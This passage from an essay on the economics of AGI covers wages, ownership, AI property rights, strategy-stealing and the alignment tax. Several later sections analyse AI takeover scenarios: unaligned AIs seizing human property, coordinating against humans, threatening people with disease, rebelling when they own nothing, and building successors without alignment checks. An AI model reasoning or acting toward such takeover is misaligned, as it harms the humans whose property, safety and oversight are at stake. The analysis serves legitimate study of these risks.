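where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *N* is land, and *T* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *aY*/*L*. AGI adds an enormous number of workers to *L*. Suppose that labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land and technology stay the same. Output then grows by a factor of only *n*<sup>1−*d*</sup>, and the wage changes by a factor of *n*<sup>−*d*</sup>.

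With a thousand times as much labour and capital, wages halve if *d* is 0.1 and fall by 87% if *d* is 0.3. Technology would have to become twice as productive in the first case, or eight times as productive in the second, to offset this. That might well happen, and Barnett himself thinks progress could keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not for ever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages could also fall much sooner if AIs multiplied faster than the railways and factories they needed to work with.

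Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth often pushed wages down to subsistence, but they couldn't stay below it for long because workers starved, which made labour scarcer and raised wages again. AIs remove this floor because they can keep working for a wage that covers only their own upkeep, which Barnett expects to cost less than a person's. He guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. He doesn't predict starvation, since people may have other income. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil even expect most people to become vastly better off while their wages collapse.

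AIs could compete with humans for land. Suppose a hectare can either grow food for ten people or hold solar panels that run 100 AIs. If each AI earns $1 a day after its other costs, their owner can offer $100 a day for the hectare. Each of the ten people must then pay at least $10 a day just for the land that grows their food, however cheaply robots farm it. The owners of AIs would probably use deserts and rooftops before good farmland, so this might take a long time. People who owned the hectare would also gain from the higher rent.

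Korinek and Suh find that a scarce resource can limit wages even if there are always tasks that only people can do. When they add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10% of income, wages in their slow scenario stop growing after about ten years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarce. The fixed supply holds back investment in machines, so automation eventually outpaces it. This is a serious problem for the optimistic case because it doesn't require AGI. Smith's limits on data centres would help, but only if they kept enough land and energy for people.

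### Whether people are like horses

American farms and cities had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, but only about three million by 1960. Comparative advantage applied to horses too, and they could presumably still do some work at a low enough price. But the economic historian Gregory Clark observed that in Britain, that price no longer covered the cost of their feed. The number of working horses there fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million in 1924. Around 1915, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses, and farmers later used much of it for other things.

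The comparison with horses shows that comparative advantage alone can't guarantee anyone enough to live on, but the comparison fails in other ways. Horses could do only a few jobs, while people have been able to move to new ones, though AGI would largely remove that difference. Other differences would last longer. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote, so they couldn't live on rent or restrict tractors by law. Their numbers fell mainly because their owners bred fewer of them, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. America's human population grew from about 100 million to 180 million over the same period.

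The number of horses has since recovered to nearly seven million. Hardly any of them do work that a machine could not do better. People keep them because they enjoy riding and like horses.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some people may likewise keep their jobs because customers want a human to do the work. The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, he defined it as goods and services whose value depends partly on a person having been involved. Carers, teachers, priests, musicians and potters might belong to it.

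Such work escapes the wage ceiling only if customers specifically want a human to do it. Restrepo thinks that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it wasn't human. Most would surely choose the AI, because they want the child to get well. But if football fans want to see a striker because he is human, a faster robot can't replace him, so the price of AI-hours doesn't limit his wage. A club that replaced its players with better robots might lose its fans, and competition would then favour clubs that kept people.

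In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that this sector will grow as AI makes other things cheap. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are. Food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. He cites a 2021 study in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes, because people want different things as they get richer. If they want more human attention next, jobs will move to the sector that provides it.

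Wages could then rise even while labour's share of income collapsed. Suppose workers receive 60% of income today, and AI makes the economy ten times larger. If people spend only a tenth of the new total on human work, and workers receive all of it, they get as much as the whole economy produces today, which is two thirds more than they get now. Imas says that labour's share may shrink, and claims only that it will not fall to zero. He is more worried about poor countries, which have grown by producing standardised goods for rich ones.

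Existing markets offer some evidence that people will keep paying for human work, but it is hard to interpret. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas. Its chief executive credited ceramic cups and handwritten notes with persuading customers to stay longer. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. However, a family that hires a tutor may want good teaching more than it wants a human teacher, and until recently it could not get good teaching without hiring a human.

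Experiments can separate the two, and their results are mixed. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports that consumers value human artwork more than AI artwork.

According to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), listeners enjoy and even prefer AI-generated songs, but their preferences shift when they learn that AI made them. An earlier study covered by MIT Sloan found that people favoured human work once they knew its source, although they had no aversion to work by AI.

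People don't always pay more for something they like more. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story written by GPT-4, labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when the label said AI, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to give up as much money or effort to find out how it ended.

Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and varied whether a print was one of many copies or the only one. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to that of AI-generated art. If a human print and an AI print would each sell for $100 as ordinary copies, the human one would sell for $144 as a unique work and the AI one for $121. That premium of about a fifth is a real advantage, but it could not support an artist who took a hundred times as long as an AI. The premium would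 have to be far larger, or the buyer would have to refuse AI work altogether.

Sellers also have a reason to lie about where their goods come from. The publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 over concerns that AI had helped to write it, which shows that publishers care whether a person wrote a book but also that it can be hard to tell. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might reserve for people, such as that of priests and judges. They note that a robot priest could hide what it was by making occasional mistakes, and that human judges might become hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer. In their model, though, enough reserved jobs could keep wages growing after machines could do everything. Work that a customer watches someone do, such as nursing or live music, should be the hardest to fake, at least until robots can pass for people.

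Carlsmith's more basic objection is that people who say everyone will want human priests and poets are assuming that "everyone" is still human and still has money to spend. An AI that buys steel and electricity has no obvious reason to want a human poet.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that people spend a share *θ* of their income on one another's work and the rest on things that AIs produce. Let *D* be their income from everything except wages, including dividends and state payments, and let *W* be their total wages. If only people buy human work, then

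$$W=\theta\,(D+W),\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,D.$$

If people spend a quarter of their income on human work, their wages equal a third of their income from other sources. With $30,000 each from those sources, they earn another $10,000 on average by working for one another. With $3,000, they earn $1,000. If they have no other income, they earn nothing, however much they value human company, because three quarters of every dollar they spend goes to the owners of AIs and doesn't come back. They could avoid this only by buying everything from one another, and they would need land to grow food.

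## The answer that humans can live off what they own

To keep buying one another's work, people need another source of income, and the obvious one is property. People and the institutions they control own nearly all of it, including the computers that AIs run on. If AI makes those assets more productive, their owners gain. Wiblin put this argument to Duvenaud in their interview, saying that as long as people own the AIs, the AIs' profits flow back to people, who end up richer than before. Hanson's 2001 model is an early version of the same argument.

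Suppose a woman with $100,000 invested and a man with nothing both lose their jobs. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, she can spend $5,000 a year without reducing her capital. If automation raises the return to 20%, she can spend $20,000 a year, or she can spend half of that and reinvest the rest, which would grow her capital to $673,000 in 20 years. His income is zero at either return, but the higher return makes him much easier to support. To pay him $5,000 a year, a government would have to take all of her income at the 5% return but only a quarter of it at 20%.

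Whether people in general could live off income from assets depends on who owns the assets, whether governments share out the income, whether owners keep saving, and whether the law keeps protecting owners who contribute nothing.

### Who owns the assets

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the best-known case that AI would make inequality extreme. It reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% had no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If wages disappeared and everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, incomes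 would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

In practice the result would probably be worse, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in houses. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots. Little of its value comes from the land, either, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

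Trammell and Patel think that until now, saving by the rich has limited its own effect on inequality. Each worker can use only so many tools, so as capital piled up, the return on it fell and wages rose. If robots could do all the work, capital would be useful without workers, and this correction would stop. Families who save more or invest better would then pull away from the rest indefinitely. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows 7% a year while the other's grows 5%, the first will be more than six times as rich after a century. The rich can already make investments that others can't, and the share of American corporate capital in private firms, which small investors mostly can't buy, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to bring in machinery and put cheap labour to work with it.

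Capital might also buy more after AGI than it does now. A rich person today has to find talented people, judge them correctly and persuade them to join, and money helps surprisingly little with any of this. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and could put far more money into it, but SpaceX became far more successful. If anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer, rich people could buy results much more directly. People without wealth would lose their best chance of acquiring any, since most new fortunes begin with somebody's work.

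Governments could make up for narrow ownership with a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion, roughly 13% of US output in 2025. Paying the same to all 8.2 billion people would cost $98 trillion, most of the world's annual output. If world output grew tenfold, the global payment would take less than a tenth of it. But much of that output might belong to companies in two or three countries, and no government has ever supported foreigners on anything like this scale.

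A public fund would give people a claim on assets themselves. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund and points to Alaska's, which has paid residents a dividend out of oil wealth since 1982. To pay every American $12,000 a year at a 5% return, a fund would need $240,000 a person, or $82 trillion in total, close to half of what American households own. At a 20% return it would need only $20 trillion, but the price of assets that everyone expected to earn 20% would soon rise. Such a claim can also be weaker than it looks. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

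Either scheme needs revenue, and Trammell and Patel think that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme. Several economists have discussed this claim, including Albrecht (2026) in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* and Tom Holden. Zvi reports in *Dos Capital* that Holden objects to the tax because, when capital is the only input, taxing it hurts investment, so it would be better to tax consumption. A heavy tax can greatly slow the growth of capital. Suppose that capital earns 20%, that owners reinvest half of their after-tax return, and that the people who receive the tax money spend it. Capital then grows at 5% a year with a 50% tax on the return, and at 9% with a 10% tax. The heavy tax raises five times as much at first, but the light one raises more after about 43 years, which is a long time to wait for someone with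 no other income.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the general public also supports a basic income and a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense while there are still jobs to retrain for, but with AGI the public's view seems sounder.

Duvenaud worries about how living on government transfers would affect politics. When people earn their own living, a neighbour's success takes nothing from them. If everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, he says, they compete for shares of it, and whatever one person gets is lost to another. The government would also have to decide whose way of life deserved support. He concedes that people could still gain together by persuading the government to enlarge the pot. Most pension systems have survived disputes over how to share public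 money, but only in societies that still needed most people to work.

### Whether owners keep saving

The woman with $100,000 could also spend too much. If she spends $10,000 a year and earns a 5% return, she runs out of money after 14 years. After AGI she could not go back to work as she could today, so one bad investment or one fraud might ruin her family permanently. If a tenth of the families that still owned something lost it all in each generation, only 35% of the original families would have anything left after ten generations.

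A whole economy can also save too little, as the most striking model in this literature shows. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, imagine people who work when young and live on their savings when old. Machines and software produce goods, which the model calls corn. People produce services, which it calls prayers. Some of the workers can also write software. The stock of code in each generation is

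$$A_t=\delta A_{t-1}+zH_t,$$

where *H* is the number of people writing code, *z* is how much each of them writes and *δ* is the fraction of old code that still works a generation later. The simulation starts with *δ* at zero, so that each generation has to write all its code afresh, and then raises it to 0.7.

A boom follows, because code that lasts is worth more. But each new generation of coders must then compete with code written by earlier ones. In the long run there is over 50% more code, and the equation implies that about half as many coders are enough to maintain it. The rest go back to producing prayers, and the price of prayers falls. Wages fall, and since young workers do all the saving in this model, the stock of machines and buildings shrinks too. The young also spend part of their savings on rights to old code, which leaves less for machines.

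The outcome depends heavily on how much of their resources the young save. Changes from the starting point are as follows.

| | Young save 20% | Young save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Physical capital in the long run | −65% | −36% |
| Interest rate in the long run | +110% | +78% |

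With low saving, better technology leaves the country poorer than it would have been without it. People who are young when the technology arrives gain the equivalent of 14.2%, while those born long afterward are 16.5% worse off. With very high saving, the country gains, and later generations live better despite slightly lower wages because their savings earn so much.

The bad result depends on the assumption that people leave nothing to their children. If families behaved as though they lived for ever, a shortage of capital would raise interest rates and they would save more. Kotlikoff defends the assumption in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, saying it is hard to find any evidence that people in rich countries widely care for the next generation in this way. His claim seems too strong for the very rich, who matter most here and plainly do leave fortunes to their heirs, but it is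 more plausible for everybody else. Capital would therefore probably survive but belong to fewer and fewer families.

Saving also need not come out of wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can own and multiply like machines. They ask when automation can pay for itself. In simplified form, the condition is

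$$s_K Y_K+s_\Lambda Y_\Lambda\ge I,$$

where *Y<sub>K</sub>* is the income from ordinary capital, *Y*<sub>Λ</sub> the income from artificial labour, each *s* the fraction that its owners save, and *I* the investment needed to keep automating. Suppose that owners save 40% of both incomes and that *I* is 20. With incomes of 30 and 10 they save 16, so workers must supply the other 4. If the income from AI rises to 25, owners save 22 and no longer need the workers' money.

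Edhan and Hellman call this point breakaway. An economy that reaches it escapes the slow decline described in *Robots Are Us*, but investors then need one less thing from workers. Breakaway makes owners safer without helping people who own little.

Owners might also stop investing because they already have all they want. In a parable by Imas, machines on an island catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts. The ten owners eat their fill, the hundred former workers can't pay for anything, and most of the machines stand idle. In his numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, and output drops by almost half. Imas thinks this is unlikely, because rich people keep finding new things to buy, savings usually flow into investment, and voters would demand help long before output collapsed. He seems right about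 output, but the workers on the island would still go hungry if the owners used the idle machines to build rockets.

### Why the law might protect idle owners

Anyone who lives off property depends on others not to take it. Zvi quotes Kulveit describing two levels of "cope". The first is the belief that one's labour will always be valuable, and the second is the belief that one's shares in AI companies always will be.

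Yet owners who contribute nothing have often kept their property. Younger people don't seize retired people's houses, though they would win a fight. In 2009 Hanson argued that the law restrains the young better than affection does, since the same law protects everybody else, and that AIs would have the same reason to respect human property. A company run by AIs would need courts to enforce its contracts with thousands of other companies. If it helped to confiscate pension funds, its lenders would wonder whether their own property was next. Habit can also protect property for centuries. The Grosvenor family acquired the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia through a marriage in 1677, and still owns much of central London.

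How strong this protection is depends partly on how much there is to take. Suppose that humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and that seizing it would disrupt trade so badly that everyone else lost a fraction *c* of theirs. Seizure pays if

$$h>c\,(1-h),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad h>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the disruption from seizing human property would cost AIs 5% of their own wealth, human property is in danger only when it exceeds about 4.8% of the total. So people would be in most danger while they still owned nearly everything but could no longer defend it. Zvi says that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have commonly had their property taken, and thinks AIs might at some point coordinate to take human property while respecting one another's.

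The law can make such a distinction with little harm to other owners. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred black people from buying land outside reserves that made up about 7% of the country. White owners' titles stayed secure, and banks went on lending against them. So *c* may be close to zero if AIs can agree on a rule that covers only humans. Such a rule would be easy to write, but it would be harder to apply if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies, because ruining the human shareholders would then frighten the others.

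In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They describe people and AIs with different goals as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. An AI that can own nothing, and that its developer may delete at any time, has little to lose by rebelling. If AIs had these rights, each side could profit from trade year after year, and would lose that profit by attacking.

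Suppose an AI would gain 100 by seizing power, has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and loses everything if it fails. The attempt is worth 10 on average, so an AI that owns nothing has reason to try. An AI with property and future trade worth 20 would do better to keep the peace, unless its chance of success rises above one in five. The proposal should therefore work best on AIs that are dangerous but not confident of winning. It also depends on people having something to offer in trade. Salib and Goldstein appeal partly to comparative advantage, but this guarantees only that some trade would benefit both sides, not that an AI would gain more from trading than from taking everything.

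Humans would lose much of their share of wealth under the proposal. Assadi has also suggested property rights for AIs, and Zvi replies that AIs with such rights would end up with all the capital even if everyone respected what humans owned. But he thinks AIs without property rights would find it very hard to trade at all. A smaller share might be worth accepting if it made humans safer, especially since it would be less tempting to steal.

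### When owners lost what they had

Duvenaud doubts that it helps much to own everything at the start. He told Wiblin that before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet other people got most of the new wealth. His impression is that the aristocrats even became slightly poorer in absolute terms.

The real history is more mixed. Many British aristocrats made a lot of money from the coal under their land and the houses built on it, and farm rents held up until cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s. Politics did them more lasting harm. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that would have taxed land, and two years later it lost its veto over such bills. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% by 1949. At 40%, a family that pays the tax at three successive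 deaths keeps 22% of what it had. The aristocrats lost their wealth to taxes set by a Parliament they no longer controlled, rather than to a mob, and few of them ever went hungry.

Other owners lost much more. English kings protected Jewish moneylenders for generations because they could tax them heavily. By 1290 the Crown had taxed them almost to ruin and was borrowing from Italian bankers. Edward I expelled the Jews that year and took their houses. The Cherokee had a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. The federal government drove them out anyway in 1838. Later losses of Native American land came through the law itself. An act of 1887 broke up reservations into individual plots, which their owners could eventually sell or lose for unpaid taxes, and by 1934 Native Americans' land had shrunk from 138 million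 acres to 48 million.

In all these cases the owners had little political power, and the people who took their property could easily identify them as a separate group. Both would be true of humans in an economy run by AIs. Large seizures are rare in modern democracies, but most owners there can vote, and the state depends on their work and taxes. The record suggests that property rights protect people much better when they also have some other source of power.

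Duvenaud imagines AIs taking human property as a moral reform. In his scenario, a few dozen people have given up on the wider economy and live in great comfort on one acre. The energy they use could run perhaps millions of artificial minds that seem more deserving, and everyone else comes to see the humans as "criminally decadent". Land reformers have said similar things about idle landlords, sometimes rightly. But Duvenaud admits that this is one of the fuzzier parts of his story, and that humans might plausibly keep collecting a small rent forever.

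### Whether powerful AIs would leave humans a little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, argued in 2024 that AIs spreading through the solar system would not leave humans the Earth's sunlight just because it is a tiny share of what the Sun gives off. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. An AI that wants as much as possible of something can use all the sunlight, so it would leave some for humans only if it wanted to or somebody made it. Humans could not buy the sunlight either, if the AI had a more valuable use for it than anything they could offer in exchange.

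Yudkowsky is even more dismissive of legal title. In a comment Zvi quotes, he says one might as well write "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and wave it at the sea.

Christiano and others have replied that an AI would need to care about humans only very slightly. Suppose that an AI gives a weight *ε* to humans living well and 1 − *ε* to its other goals, and that those goals gain in proportion to the resources it spends on them. If sparing humans costs a fraction *k* of its resources, it spares them when

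$$\varepsilon>(1-\varepsilon)\,k,$$

which for small numbers means roughly when *ε* is greater than *k*. If *k* is one part in 2.2 billion, a concern of one part in a billion is enough. AIs that learn from human writing and human approval might well acquire that much. People have it for other species, and pay for nature reserves full of animals that do nothing for them. Even Arnault gives away a great deal more than $77 when he cares about something. In 2019 he and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral of Notre-Dame.

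Such a small kindness would barely set an AI back in competition with other AIs. If two AIs start at the same size and each grow by 10% a year, but one gives up one part in 2.2 billion of its growth for humans, the other would need about 15 billion years to become twice as large as the one that helps humans.

But *k* is this small only for AIs that have the whole solar system to use. While AIs are still competing for room on Earth, people's farms and cities take up much of the land, with farming alone using more than a third. If sparing humans takes a tenth of the AIs' resources, a concern of one part in a billion is far too weak to protect them. A rival that did not spare humans would be twice as large as one that did after 69 years. So the most dangerous time might come before AIs expand into space, when they are already strong enough to take the Earth but still short of land and energy.

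AIs would also have to care about humans roughly as they are and want to be. People care about dogs, and have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, objects that an AI with slight concern for humans would probably care about something that only resembles human welfare, and could satisfy that concern without leaving actual people alone. Christiano himself is not very confident. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, which implies about a 50% chance that most people would survive a takeover. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AIs with all the power would certainly kill everyone, but it is too uncertain for people to stake their future on.

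### What owners would still control

Even if the law always protected human property, humans' share of wealth could still shrink, because people have to eat and so can't reinvest everything they earn. Suppose that humans and AIs both earn 5% a year on their wealth, and that humans start with 99% of all wealth. If humans spend 2% of their wealth each year and AIs spend 0.5%, AIs catch up after about 318 years, by which time human wealth has grown about 12,000-fold. Zvi would happily accept a thousand times his current wealth and freedom from ageing, even if somebody else owned galaxies, but he accepts that great wealth can turn into power over everyone else.

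People can also own a company without running it. Most small shareholders already let a fund manager cast their votes. If AIs made decisions too quickly and too well for people to follow, a shareholder could collect her dividends for years without knowing what the company was doing, and would find it hard to object if the dividends stopped.

Duvenaud's other example is the monarch, an owner who also once had absolute power. In 1760 George III surrendered the income from the Crown's lands to Parliament in return for a fixed annual payment. The Crown Estate still formally belongs to the monarch, who can't sell it and doesn't manage it. The government keeps most of the profit and pays the royal household by a formula. When offshore wind farms made the estate much more profitable, the government cut the King's rate from 25% of the profits to 12%.

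## The answer that AIs will compete on humans' behalf

An owner who can't keep up with his own company could have an AI read the accounts, cast his shareholder votes and warn him if the managers were working against him. On a larger scale, AIs could earn, bargain and if necessary fight for people. On this view, human labour will lose but human goals need not, because the AIs that win could be working for people. In Carlsmith's terms, human values would still direct the artificial labour.

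The answer depends on AIs being aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals of the person or group they work for. It contradicts the fifth premise, that nothing protects people once institutions stop needing them. If the answer is right, people could lose their wages but keep control and their share of wealth.

### Copying the rival

The main argument for this answer resembles an old proof about games, which mathematicians call strategy stealing. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves second cannot have a strategy that always wins. If she had one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow her strategy as if he were the second player, since an extra mark never hurts him. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof works even if the first player doesn't know the strategy, because he could use any strategy that she could.

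The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a related result about groups in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. The players in these games divide a fixed prize under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose 99 of 100 players belong to one group and the last is their rival. If each of the 99 independently copies the rival's method, all 100 players expect the same share of the prize, however clever the method is. The rival can therefore expect 1% and the group 99%.

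More generally, a group that is at least *n* times as large as its opponents, for a whole number *n*, can expect at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the prize. The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. Suppose that five players each choose red or blue, and those who choose the less popular colour split the prize. Two of them work together and choose one of each. If the other three all choose the same colour, they get nothing. If they split two and one, the less popular colour has one player from each side, so the three get half the prize, which is the most they can get despite being 60% of the players. A minority may be guaranteed almost nothing, because some games reward the larger side for its size. The argument is therefore most reassuring while people still have a very large lead.

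Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, each group could gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI by having other AIs copy its methods. Each group should then end up with as much influence as the unaligned AI, so people should keep about 99% of influence in the long run.

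For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would start by buying mines and chip factories, doing research and looking for allies. AIs working for people could do the same, and the two sides would differ only in how they finally used what they had gained. People would not have to decide their final goals in advance, as long as their AIs gained influence flexible enough to serve whatever people later wanted.

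However, real competitors don't start from identical positions. If a rival grows rich from the best harbour on a coast, a competitor in the desert can't copy it by building a port. Taylor acknowledges this problem. People would instead have to copy the rival's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and she says it isn't obvious what that would mean. They would also have to know something about the rival's strategy, or have AIs good enough to think of it.

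### Ways that copying could fail

Christiano calls the idea an assumption because it could be false in several ways. The most important is that people may not be able to align their AIs. An unaligned AI can use all its intelligence for its own ends, and people can't copy its best ideas if they can't get equally intelligent AIs to work for them. A firm has a similar problem if its competitor has brilliant lawyers and the firm can't trust any lawyer that good.

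People are also easier to threaten than AIs. An AI could threaten to release a disease that kills people but doesn't harm machines. The AIs on the human side couldn't make an equal threat against a rival that kept copies of itself in a dozen places.

People also care about the present. If they set aside half of what they own to enjoy now and compete with the rest, they have 49.5 units against the rival's one, and can expect about 98% of influence instead of 99%. Christiano thinks this gives unaligned AIs only a one-time advantage. That is right if people set the resources aside once, but the advantage keeps growing if people continue to spend more than the AIs do, as owners who live off their wealth would.

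In a discussion of the essay, Christiano added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would be worse than wasting them, because the AI would gain what people lost. If people handed over 1% of their holdings every year, and both sides' holdings otherwise grew equally fast, people would own less than half of everything after 68 years.

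Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, argued in the same discussion that an AI can't both defer to people and compete well, because an AI that goes along with people's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano replied that the owner should ask the AI to make her money and keep her in control of the business and its profits, rather than give it orders like "start a car company". This keeps many of her mistakes out of the AI's decisions, but the AI then has to judge for itself what counts as her being in control, and she may not be able to tell if it judges wrongly.

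### What an alignment tax does

Even if people can align their AIs, they may face a tax for doing so. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. markovial and Dakara expect the tax to fall somewhere between two extremes. If it were zero, nobody would have a reason to use an unaligned AI. If it were total, an aligned AI could do nothing useful, and people would have to choose between unaligned AI and none.

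A small tax can matter a lot if it slows growth. By the earlier calculation about growing fortunes, a 99-to-1 lead over an unaligned rival lasts ln 99 (about 4.6) divided by the yearly gap in growth, in years. If the human side grows one percentage point a year more slowly, the rival catches up in about 460 years. If it grows ten points more slowly, that takes about 46 years. After a century, people still hold 97% in the first case but only 0.4% in the second.

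A tax that falls on people only once is much less dangerous. If aligning their AIs uses a tenth of their resources at the start and none afterwards, their share falls to 98.9% and stays there. So a developer who spends an extra year making an AI safe may lose less in the end than one whose AI is slightly slower at everything it does.

When growth is faster, the same inefficiency ends people's lead sooner. Suppose people's holdings grow 90% as fast as the rival's. If the rival grows at 5% a year, the gap in growth rates is half a percentage point and people keep their lead for about 920 years. If AI raises the rival's growth to 100% a year, the gap is ten points and the lead lasts 46 years.

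Either way, the rival must multiply its holdings by about 10<sup>20</sup> to catch up, and that much growth may not be possible. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as people use today. If holdings grew in proportion to power and nobody left the solar system, people would still have about 77% of all holdings when the two sides together were using all the Sun's power. They would keep that share only if the rival couldn't take it by force.

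Christiano says that people can accept the tax or researchers can reduce it. Accepting it is difficult under free competition, because anyone who refuses gains an advantage over those who accept. Reducing it would let companies use aligned AIs without losing to their competitors.

Researchers have measured one part of the tax, which is how much safety training reduces a model's other abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this work to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In another study, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that improved safety more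 also reduced general abilities more. Several methods reduced the loss, but a slight disadvantage remained.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes one such method, defines the tax as the amount by which a model's reasoning performance falls after safety training, or zero if it doesn't fall. A model that scores 80 before training has a tax of 2 if it scores 78 afterwards, and zero if it scores 81. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that some loss is unavoidable, since results depend on how researchers train and test the models.

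Safety training that makes an agent less capable may not make it safer. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers have wrongly applied refusal training, a method designed for chatbots, to agents that send messages, move money and delete files. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes sense because the harm lies in what it writes. But whether an agent should delete a file depends on whose file it is and what the user allowed. Li and Zhao say that refusal training makes agents less capable and, if anything, less secure.

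These studies suggest that the technical tax could be small. But most of them measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and how well it does on tests, which is much easier than measuring how much it would disadvantage an AI to serve somebody's interests for decades. Some kinds of alignment may even pay for themselves, because customers prefer an AI that does what they ask.

### Disadvantages that come from the goals themselves

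Suppose researchers eliminated this tax, so that getting an AI to pursue human goals was no harder or more expensive than getting it to pursue any others. Carlsmith argues that people could still lose, because some goals are easier to compete for than others.

Moral constraints are one disadvantage because, as Hendrycks argued, an AI that isn't allowed to break the rules will lose some business to one that is. Its owner could let it lie as its rival does, but she would then give up part of what she was competing to protect. Honesty also has advantages, since people avoid trading with known cheats. And liberal democracies have been freer and more powerful than most of their rivals. Carlsmith replies that liberal democracy has succeeded for only a century, against few of the political systems that might exist. A crueller system might do better once AIs did the work.

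Having to protect human bodies also puts AIs at a disadvantage. People are easy to threaten, and they need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures, all of which the AIs protecting them have to defend. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can abandon a planet when defending it takes too many resources.

Rivals may also care less about whether their values change. An AI that designs its own successor on people's behalf should check that the successor will still work for them. Suppose designing a successor takes ten months and checking it takes two. In ten years, a side that does the checks goes through ten generations, and a side that skips them goes through twelve. If each generation is 50% more capable than the last, the side that skips the checks ends up more than twice as capable. Its latest AIs may have quite different goals from the first ones, but that is no disadvantage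 to a rival that doesn't mind. Although the American colonies that England founded later fought it for independence, they spread its language and law much further than it could have done alone.

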